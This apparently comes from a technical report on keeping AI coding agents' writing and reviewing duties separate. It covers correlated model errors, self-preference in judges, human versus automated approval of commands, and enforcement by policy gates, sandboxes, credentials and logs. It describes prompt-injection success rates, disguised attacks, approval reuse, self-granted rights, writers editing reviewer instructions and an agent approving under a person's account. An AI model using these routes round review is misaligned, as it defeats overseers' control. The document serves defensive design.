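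Much of the measured self-preference may have been poor judgement. A model that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the preference judges showed for these substitutes. The effect vanished when the researchers reran the news-summary test, but some preference remained on other tasks, including programming problems.

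Later results are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after allowing for the quality of the work and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical answers by comparing each judge's ranking of an answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Judges favoured answers from related models about as much as their own, and hiding the author's identity hardly reduced the bias.

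Starting a new session cannot remove this preference, because the new instance favors the same kind of text as the one that wrote the work. For the software team, the preference matters most when a reviewer chooses between patches from different models, and less when the reviewer decides whether a single patch meets the ticket.

### What to give the fresh reviewer

A new session removes commitment only if the reviewer does not receive the writer's account of its work along with the change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of code-review agents, every model approved one faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both described the intended behavior, which the code did not implement. The agents also rarely ran the code they were reviewing and relied mostly on reading it.

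For the tax-rounding change, the orchestrating program should therefore give the reviewer the ticket and the code, but not the writer's conversation or its summary. In Song's experiment, reviewers who also received the original request scored lower than those who saw only the item, though not significantly. But the reviewer needs the ticket, because the correct rounding rule is stated nowhere else. The team can tell the reviewer to treat comments as claims to check, and to run the code on invoices with known correct totals. Those totals should come from a person or a different model, because a fresh instance of the same model may misread the ticket just as the writer did.

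## Choosing a reviewer whose errors differ

Running the reviewer in a new session changes only what it has already seen. The team can also choose a reviewer with different instructions, a different underlying model or a different developer, use a person instead, or change whom the reviewer answers to. Some of these differences reduce shared mistakes, and others mainly make deliberate wrongdoing harder.

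| What differs | Effect on mistakes | Effect on deliberate wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Largely removes self-attribution bias | Keeps out planted text that only the writer has read |
| Instructions | May draw attention to other faults, though the evidence is thin | Helps only if the writer cannot edit them |
| Underlying model | Removes some shared errors | May stop an attack tuned to the writer's model |
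| Developer | Makes the training less alike | Limits the harm if someone has tampered with one developer's models |
| Human or machine | Brings different weaknesses and outside knowledge | Adds someone who can refuse and who is answerable |
| Whom the reviewer answers to | Little by itself | Removes pressure to approve |

Song covers part of this list with four kinds of independence: context, temporal (the reviewer has no memory of reviewing the item before), structural (the reviewer is not subordinate to the writer) and model. Engineers who check spacecraft software put more weight on who is in charge. NASA lists technical, managerial and financial independence for the outside teams that check its software, and the National Academies define independence as a team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. The auditors in Gujarat may have had technical independence, but they lacked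 managerial and financial independence while plants chose and paid them.

A reviewer from another developer can be easier to hijack than the agent whose work it reviews, so using a different model does not reliably protect against an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attacks tuned to Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running without extra safeguards, and in 0.09% of attempts against newer Claude models.

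### When both miss the same fault

Suppose the writer checks its work before submitting it, and a reviewer then checks it again. Let p₁ be the share of faults the writer misses, and p₂ the share the reviewer would miss among the same faults. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what both would miss if their errors were independent. The second adds the effect of ρ, the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if one party missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and positive if they tend to miss the same faults. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, because √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of an event with probability p. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to pairs of models that judge the same claims.

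If each party misses 20% of faults, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Both miss | Share of the writer's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row, so testing the reviewer alone would not reveal the difference. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the two parties have error rates of 10% and 5%. Both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but they could both be wrong in up to 5%, since the overlap cannot exceed the smaller rate.

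The reviewer's accuracy also matters. At ρ = 0.25, halving the reviewer's miss rate to 10% cuts the joint miss rate from 8% to 5%. Removing the correlation instead would cut it to 4%.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a separate leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known link, agreed on 99.87%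 of the questions both got wrong.

These percentages describe which wrong answers two models give when both err, while ρ describes how often they err together, so the percentages are not values of ρ. But they do show how a reviewer can approve a wrong answer. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

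Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ directly for 15 open-weight models from five families. Each model judged true and false statements, and the researchers used two simple classifiers to read its verdict from its internal activity.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false statement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| ρ, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |
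| Both accept a false statement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors with both classifiers, but it hardly changed how many false statements both models accepted. Correlation accounted for only about half of this shared error, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered much more than whether the models shared a family.

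Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, are more favourable to using a reviewer from a different model family. They had models check their own and other models' answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Results improved most when the checker came from another family and least when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The more two models' answers resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

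This setting is closer to code review, because the checker judges another model's work instead of a fixed statement. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may overlap more in this setting. Part of the benefit in the other experiment may arise simply because a strong model that checks other families' work often checks weaker models, which leave more errors to find.

Adding reviewers does not get round the overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average ρ was 0.39. The number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is roughly

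k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

Kohli also reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the answers, which left the effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. But all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so giving each reviewer a different checklist might still help.

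### Shared misses in code

The models in these experiments are mostly old, and none of the tasks was code review. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight recent models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox. Individually, the models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The best four each found about three in four, so if their errors were independent, those four together would have missed about one flaw (0.25⁴ × 265), but all eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

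A second reviewer would still have helped. Even the best model missed more than a fifth of the flaws, while all eight together missed under 9%. The reviewers usually failed at diagnosis. In 68% of misses, the model had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly, so telling reviewers to read more files may do little. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* similarly reports that agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

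Different models also tend to fail on the same coding requests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the agent's earlier work. On 16% of the chains, all ten agents failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have been expected to fail on fewer than one of the 280 chains. Stronger models completed more requests, but not different ones. When agents judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time.

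The agents did better with a check from outside the models. Hidden tests, taken from the original human developers' work, determined whether each request had succeeded. Telling the agent that its work had failed and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. For the invoicing program, tests with totals worked out by an accountant may therefore be a more useful check on the writer than another language model would be.

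### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested two models in every pairing of writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, then had to produce a final program without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per task |
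|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

Most of the improvement in Codex's drafts came from Codex reviewing its own work, which gained it 12.9 percentage points. Claude's review added a further 5.2 points, or six tasks. Claude was the better programmer, so those six tasks may reflect its greater ability rather than its different errors. Using a different model as reviewer does not guarantee an improvement, since Codex broke 13 working programs and fixed only three when it reviewed Claude's drafts. Claude working alone passed slightly more tasks than Claude reviewing Codex, at about half the cost.

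The prompt probably made Codex look worse as a reviewer than it would be on the software team, because it required every reviewer to output a complete program and so act as a second writer. Under the team's history-based rules, a reviewer that rewrites a change becomes a co-author, and someone else has to approve it. A reviewer that could only accept or reject would not have broken any of the 13 programs, though it might have rejected some of them. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and short competition problems, so it does not show how either model would review changes to a large program.

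### What a second model adds

Song measured what a second review adds when it comes from a different model. The test used the same 30 items and 150 planted errors as the comparison of new and continuing sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced the items and reviewed them, and Song added reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They overlapped considerably, with 35 errors in common, but each found many that the other missed. Both missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The formula gives a ρ of about 0.31 for these counts.

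This comparison cannot show whether the mixed pair did better because its reviewers differed or because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, but the difference was not significant. The 56.7% figure is also the highest from any combination of runs. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

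A weaker outside reviewer did not help in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, had an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the request and 27.0% when it did not, compared with 28.6% for a fresh session of Claude. On the ten code items, Claude also scored higher than GPT-5.4, at 40.7% against 37.2%, but ten items are too few to establish that the writer's own model reviews code better.

Different training also introduces some new errors. Among 1,995 false alarms from the outside models, Song's keyword search attributed 187 to the reviewer's own training, and 136 of those were objections that a feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer trained before the release of a software library may reject correct code for using it.

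### The human reviewer

People seem to share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Neither result measures how much a person's errors overlap with a model's, the overlap that matters when a person reviews an agent's work.

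The best evidence on people who approve agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Each tester used Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its proposed commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

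Human reviewers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which uses a classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human reviewers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how the two sets of results overlapped:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it |
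|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

These counts give a ρ of about 0.09, so the errors were nearly independent. But adding the person's decision to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who misses 86% of the dangerous commands they see adds little, even if their errors differ from those of the automated check.

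Anthropic sells the product and was making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have had more to lose and known better which commands were unusual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the study. The commands were also planted, so the study does not show whether the check would share Claude's mistakes.

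The check did somewhat worse on an earlier Anthropic benchmark cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. There, it missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The programmer Simon Willison noted that in the newer study, 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

Approving a command in the middle of a task also differs from reviewing a finished change. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents. These rates do not measure whether the rejections were right, but they suggest that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about many small ones.

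A human approver also offers benefits that a detection rate does not measure. A manager may have authority to accept a risk for the company, such as releasing the tax correction with a known minor fault to meet a filing deadline. A person can ask the customer what an ambiguous ticket meant, which may resolve a misunderstanding that every model shares. The company can hold that person responsible afterwards, which it cannot do with an agent instance that has already ended. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

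Holding a person accountable for approvals does not make them attentive, though. If they sign off hundreds of changes a day, their approval gives the company very little extra protection. The software team should let automated checks handle routine commands and ask a person to approve a few important releases, showing them the ticket, the test results and any disagreement between reviewers.

### A stronger reviewer or a different one

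A team often has to choose between a strong reviewer from the writer's own model family and a weaker one from another family. The formula shows how much less accurate the second reviewer can be and still be the better choice. Suppose the writer misses 20% of faults and the correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' first pair, 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

| Reviewer | Misses alone | ρ | Both miss |
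|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Different family | 14% | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |

If two reviewers are equally accurate, the one from a different model family than the writer is better. If the same-family reviewer misses 10% of faults, the other reviewer loses its advantage once it misses about 14%. A reviewer whose errors were completely independent of the writer's could miss almost 32% and still do as well as the same-family reviewer. Few language models are likely to be that independent, but a good set of tests written by someone else might be.

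Stronger reviewers may also raise fewer false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compares a stronger and a weaker model in each of two pairs from the same developer. The stronger models wrongly rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of correct programs, and the weaker ones 18.6% and 18.4%.

A reasonable rule is therefore to choose the stronger reviewer unless the different one is nearly as accurate, and to choose the different one when they are about equal. "Nearly" means within about four percentage points in this example, but the correlations come from true-or-false statements and may not hold for code. The team can replace them with a direct test:

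1. Collect changes that the writer really made, including some that passed its own checks but later proved faulty.
2. Give the same changes to both candidate reviewers in new sessions.
3. Count how many faulty changes each one approves and how many good ones it rejects.
4. Choose the one that approves fewer faulty changes, unless it rejects too many good ones to be practical.

This test needs no estimate of ρ, because a reviewer that shares the writer's errors will approve more of the writer's faulty changes. But it needs a fair number of faulty changes. If one reviewer approves 30 of 100 and the other approves 35, the difference may well be chance. The team can use the results as review scores when it assigns roles. In the earlier example, the team would score agent 3 separately on agent 1's changes instead of forbidding the review just because the two agents share a model.

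The rule applies only to mistakes. If the team is worried that someone has tampered with a developer's models, a stronger model from that developer is no safer, and the reviewer should come from a different developer. For changes that move money, the team can require approval from both candidates. This cannot let through more faulty changes than the stricter candidate would alone, but it will reject more good ones.

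## Enforcing the separation outside the model

Even a well-chosen reviewer doesn't help if the agent that wrote a change can deploy it without review. Many multi-agent systems define roles only in prompts, such as "you are the reviewer" for one instance and "get approval before you deploy" for another. If both instances have the same permissions, the separation of duties depends entirely on the models following their prompts.

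In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing tested how reliably three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI, obeyed a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Jing gave each model 150 proposed actions five times and recorded whether it would carry them out, ask for confirmation or refuse. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. A model's five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the least random setting.

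The 78.1% includes requests for confirmation, which Jing counts as permission on the assumption that no separate party is there to answer and the agent approves its own request. One model never refused anything but asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers, so Jing counts it as permitting every dangerous operation. The figure therefore overstates how often the models disobeyed the prompt, but it is a reasonable estimate of what would go ahead if nobody else had to agree.

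*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock), a design from the network company Cloudflare, uses the prompt only to state what an agent should do. It enforces restrictions in the network and in the *harness*, the program that carries out the model's requests. Even if a model ignores an instruction not to deploy, it cannot use a deployment key that the harness withholds.

### A gate between the agent and the machine

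Jing's design divides the handling of each action among four parts:

1. The planner drafts the action, either as a command or as a structured record of the operation and the files it affects.
2. The policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 written rules, allows the action, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate denies it.
3. The executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
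4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot change the gate, its rules or the log. Jing compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and the third carried them out.

For the software team, a gate could block deployment of any version that lacks an approval from someone outside the version's list of authors. That would enforce the team's history-based rules whatever the agents' prompts contained. The team would still need its reviewer to judge whether the tax-rounding change is correct, since fixed rules cannot determine that.

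Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised attacks. Five of the disguised attacks could never have run, which left 117.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Share of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four parts | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four parts and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

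A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on what a program can change, regardless of who approved the program. It stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four parts, so the fall from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the sandbox and not from the division of roles. Of the 106 attacks that the full set-up stopped, the basic gate stopped 64 and the other features of the four-part design stopped another 15. Jing did not test a sandbox without a gate, so the results do not show how much protection the four roles would add for an agent that already runs in a sandbox.

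The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. The two rates agree partly by luck, because those 5 attacks were not the ones the simulation had predicted.

The full set-up wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous actions, apparently 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. This result is easier to compare with the prompted models' 78.1%. It again counts asking a person as allowing the action.

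The full set-up refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), but the gate refused none of them. The sandbox let the agent write to fewer places than the gate did, so some approved tasks failed when the executor tried to carry them out. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of permitted locations would probably prevent some of these refusals.

### Separate credentials

If the writer and the reviewer share a key, the gate cannot distinguish the reviewer's approval from one the writer gave itself. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity and a named human owner for every agent, and warns that shared secrets erase accountability and make it slower to cancel an agent's access. *Composite Identity*, a developers' guide from the code-hosting company GitLab, adds that when several features share an account, the same user might appear to both create and review a change.

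Silverlock proposes a credential that lasts only as long as one task. It works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a stolen credential is useless by itself. But a task in this design includes all the work in one run, even work by other agents. If the software team treated a whole ticket as one task, the writer and reviewer would share limits. The team should make each duty a separate task, with a separate credential for each instance.

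### Approvals for exact contents, used once

An approval should apply only to the exact bytes that the reviewer approved. Otherwise, a harmless file could pass review and a different one could run. An early version of Jing's system had this fault because it checked the description of an approved action but not the file itself. Adding a check of the file's digest just before execution raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

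Code-hosting services offer a simpler form of this rule. GitHub lets a team cancel existing approvals whenever someone adds to a change, and recommends this to teams worried that unapproved content could get into approved changes.

The digest should cover everything that affects the result, including any settings files and outside libraries the program uses. If the invoicing program reads its rounding method from a settings file, for example, someone could change how it rounds without changing the approved code.

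Each approval should also work only once. Suppose the reviewer approves version 12 of the invoicing program, and the team later replaces it with version 13 to correct a fault. If the old approval still works, a hijacked deployer can put the faulty version back, because its digest will match the one approved. Returning to version 12 in an emergency should require a new approval.

The system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval before Jing made approvals single-use, and all of them afterwards. The executor itself marks an approval as used, because a separate program might fail to do so and leave the approval valid.

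### Granting and delegating rights

These checks are useless if the writer can give itself the right to approve. L3M, the system from Amazon researchers that bars agents from granting themselves rights, stores each agent's rights where that agent cannot write. When an agent asks to start another, the harness looks up the first agent's rights and applies this rule:

rights(child) ⊆ rights(parent)

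The symbol ⊆ means the parent must already have every right the child would receive. If the request includes any other right, the harness refuses the whole request. The same rule applies when the child starts another agent, so no agent in the chain can receive a right its parent lacks.

A writer that has no right to approve changes therefore cannot start a second instance to approve its own.

The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that no child starts with more rights than its parent can give. The proved limit for a whole family of agents is slightly looser, because a child can also receive access to its parent's own working files, which are not in the parent's stored list of rights. The proof does not cover rights that a person adds later.

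A child agent limited to its parent's rights can still end up with conflicting duties if the parent already combines them. For example, an orchestrating program that can both write and approve could pass both rights to one child. The software team therefore has to ensure that every grant of rights is checked against the conflict matrix. A separate gate should do this, since an orchestrating model could be misled into skipping the check.

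### A log that the agents cannot write

In L3M, only the harness writes an agent's log, so agents can't cover up their actions the way Leeson did. Silverlock likewise builds the log from events that the harness, the network and the other controls record, because an attacker who can influence a model's actions can also influence its record of them.

Jing's design only partly follows this rule. The agent cannot write to the log, but the executor records its own use of approvals. This is less risky than letting a model keep its own record, because the executor is fixed code. Jing also stores a digest of that code where the agent cannot access it, so an auditor can detect any change.

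A log can also lose records without any tampering. Jing's log lost 9.7% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. Making the processes take turns eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A team that runs many agents at once should therefore check that every deployment has a matching log entry.

### Writing and running code in L3M

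Operating systems often let a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both, so an attacker who writes code there cannot run it. L3M applies the same idea to agents. One party writes a file, another approves its exact contents, and a third runs it.

In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, and a person approves the edited file. Agents cannot use the approval command. The approval covers the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any later edit to these files cancels the approval. The model cannot supply extra instructions when the commands run.

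Larger builds have three stages, which L3M can split between two agents:

| Stage | Agent | What it can read | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of the libraries needed | Yes |
| Build | Builder | The source code | No |
| Run | Runner | The finished program | No |

An attacker who hijacks the builder can make it produce a harmful program, but the builder doesn't have permission to run it. The runner cannot alter the program and can write only to a new output folder. But compiling a program can itself run code that the writer supplied, so the build stage needs its own sandbox, no matter who runs the finished program.

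L3M can also have a second model review risky actions. The reviewer reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the action is safe. It has no tools, so text planted in the proposal might change its verdict but cannot make it do anything else. If the two models still disagree after a short exchange, the harness refers the decision to a person. If the reviewer can't be reached, L3M treats that as an objection.

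In tests on 37 command-line tasks, 2.4% of reviewed actions reached the point where a person would decide. Review increased model calls by about 85% and did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. The tests did not measure how many harmful actions the reviewer caught, and *L3M* treats review as an extra precaution rather than a boundary.

A reviewer without tools cannot run the invoicing program, but the tester can run it in a sandbox. The harness should deliver the results directly to the reviewer so that the writer cannot alter them. This arrangement requires separate agents for testing and review, even though the conflict matrix allows one agent to do both.

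Limiting what agents may do also reduces how many tasks they complete. L3M's agents solved 41.7% of the 37 tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had access to a command line and no review, but 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. Claude Code solved 59.5% with the same model and its permission checks turned off. The researchers had not tuned L3M for performance, which may explain part of the gap with Claude Code.

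L3M always enforces the ban on granting oneself rights, but separating the builder from the runner and keeping private data apart from the network are optional. A person can still give one agent access to both private data and the network.

### Keeping private data away from the network

An agent that can read private code and also send messages to the internet can leak the code, either by mistake or because an attacker has hijacked it. L3M lets a team divide the work between a private agent, which can read the code but has no network access, and a researcher, which can use the network but cannot read the project's files. The two communicate only by messages. For example, the private agent might ask how a country's tax authority requires businesses to round invoices, and the researcher would look it up.

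However much the researcher sends out, it can reveal no more about the code than the private agent's messages contained. *L3M* expresses this limit as

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

S is the private code, M is everything the private agent sends to the researcher, and E is everything the researcher sends out. Z is the public information available to the researcher, and k is the total length of M in bytes. I(S; E | Z) measures how much E reveals about S to someone who already knows Z.

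The first inequality holds because everything the researcher knows about the code comes from M, and rewriting or repeating M cannot add information. The second holds because M cannot contain more information about the code than it contains in total, H(M | Z). The third holds because a byte has 8 bits.

If the private agent sends 100 bytes in total, at most 800 bits can leak. That is too little to copy a large program but enough for a 256-bit encryption key, which takes only 32 bytes. The limit depends on the total size of all messages, so ten 100-byte messages could leak up to 8,000 bits.

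The bound rests on several conditions:

- The researcher must have no other source of information about the code, such as a shared folder or a memory store.
- The messages must have a fixed total length, with padding if necessary. Otherwise, the private agent could convey information through the length.
- The timing and number of messages must reveal nothing, or the calculation must count what they reveal.

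The two agents' permissions do not ensure these conditions, and L3M does not yet enforce a limit on k. Using two agents is therefore not enough to guarantee the bound, and the channel also needs careful design.

An extension that has been designed but not built would reduce the leak much further. The researcher would send back a numbered list of N options, and the private agent would reply with a number. One choice reveals at most log₂ N bits, or 3 bits for eight options. This works only if the reply contains nothing but the number and if the researcher can understand the options without private information.

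L3M can also use a short list of answers to limit what comes in. If a ticket's comments may contain planted instructions, a fresh agent with no file or network access could read them and answer a fixed question with only "yes", "no" or "unclear". An attacker could make the answer wrong but could not send instructions through it. This would help sort tickets, but the writer still needs the full request to make the change.

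Silverlock lets a single agent start with access to both private data and the network. When the agent asks to read protected data, the harness removes outside destinations from the agent's permissions and releases the data only after every control confirms the change. The agent cannot regain those destinations during the task. This resembles the Chinese Wall and is simpler than running two agents, but any later work that needs the network has to start as a new task.

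### The person behind the agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to change the rounding rule and then approves the result. The agent and the developer have different accounts, but the developer's intention, or misunderstanding, shapes both the change and the approval. A check that only compares accounts would miss this.

GitHub, a code-hosting service, has a Copilot cloud agent that writes changes and submits them as pull requests, which are proposals for others to review. The user who asked for a pull request can record an approval, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". Somebody else must therefore approve it, though only in projects that require approvals.

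GitHub also records the user who asked for the change as a co-author. The agent can add code to only one branch and cannot approve or merge a pull request.

GitLab reaches a similar result by listing the person who instructed the agent as the author of the agent's changes. By default, GitLab users cannot approve their own changes, so that person cannot approve the agent's work, as they could if the agent were listed as the author. GitLab's user guide *Composite identity* treats prompting an AI system to write code as equivalent to writing it under compliance rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. The agent also gets either the requester's role or its own account's role, whichever is more restrictive.

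GitLab's rule does not cover work that starts automatically, because no person made the request. Whoever set up a nightly job might be able to approve the changes it produces. The software team can prevent this by treating the agent's named owner, and anyone who set up the schedule, as requesters.

Another gap may open when the approver is also an agent. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended full automatic reviews by Copilot to changes written by its own cloud agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number, though this setting is off by default. GitHub's documentation still calls for a person to review and merge the cloud agent's changes. But if Copilot's approval also counted for those changes, and the project required only one approval, the person who requested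 them might be the only human involved. A team that turns the setting on should separately require approval from a second person.

Copilot's reviewer also reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, according to GitHub. This lets a team try out new instructions, but it also lets a writer edit the instructions for reviewing its own work. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and should exclude the instruction files.

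The software team should therefore add everyone who asked an agent to work on a change, and the owner of any automatic job that started it, to that change's list of authors, so that their approvals do not count. Requesters should still check the result, because they may know best what they meant, and their objections can still stop a release. On a team of two, whenever one person asks for a change, the other has to approve it. A developer working alone cannot meet this rule, even with a second account.

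## Testing whether the duties are separate in practice

Bashi AI, a London startup that builds software for credit funds, requires someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes, not counting automatic library updates, and every one had such an approval. But the technical lead reports in *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) that for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead, who kept no note of which ones a person had decided.

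Duties can be less separate than they look, even when a team has sound rules and a working gate. The team can test this by working out which groups of agents can get a change into service. It can also give the reviewer changes with known faults and count how many it stops.

### Which groups can bring about each outcome

*AuthorityLens*, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, measures what the parties in a system can actually do, whatever their roles are called. It works in three steps:

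1. List the outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. Each outcome is a result and not a tool, so a deployment counts only if the running program changes.
2. For each outcome, find the minimal sufficient coalitions. These are the groups that can bring it about together and could not do so without every member.
3. Use the coalitions to calculate how many of the outcomes are reachable, how many parties they take on average, and how much authority each party has.

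A party scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone. If the smallest coalition that includes it has two members, it scores 1/2, and if that coalition has three members, 1/3. It scores 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. Its authority is the average over all n outcomes on the list:

authority(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

Here d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes party p.

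Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes and applied the method to three coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex in the mode where it asks the user to approve riskier actions. In that mode, the assistant (the model that does the work) can bring about 318 of the outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval, but it cannot bring about the other two.

- Share of outcomes reachable: 597/599 = 0.997
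- Average number of parties: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467
- Assistant's authority: (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764
- User's authority: (279/2)/599 = 0.233

The two authority scores do not have to add up to 1, because each measures what a party could do rather than its share of a total.

### Three coding tools

| Tool and mode | Outcomes reachable, of 599 | Reachable by one party alone | Average parties needed |
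|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
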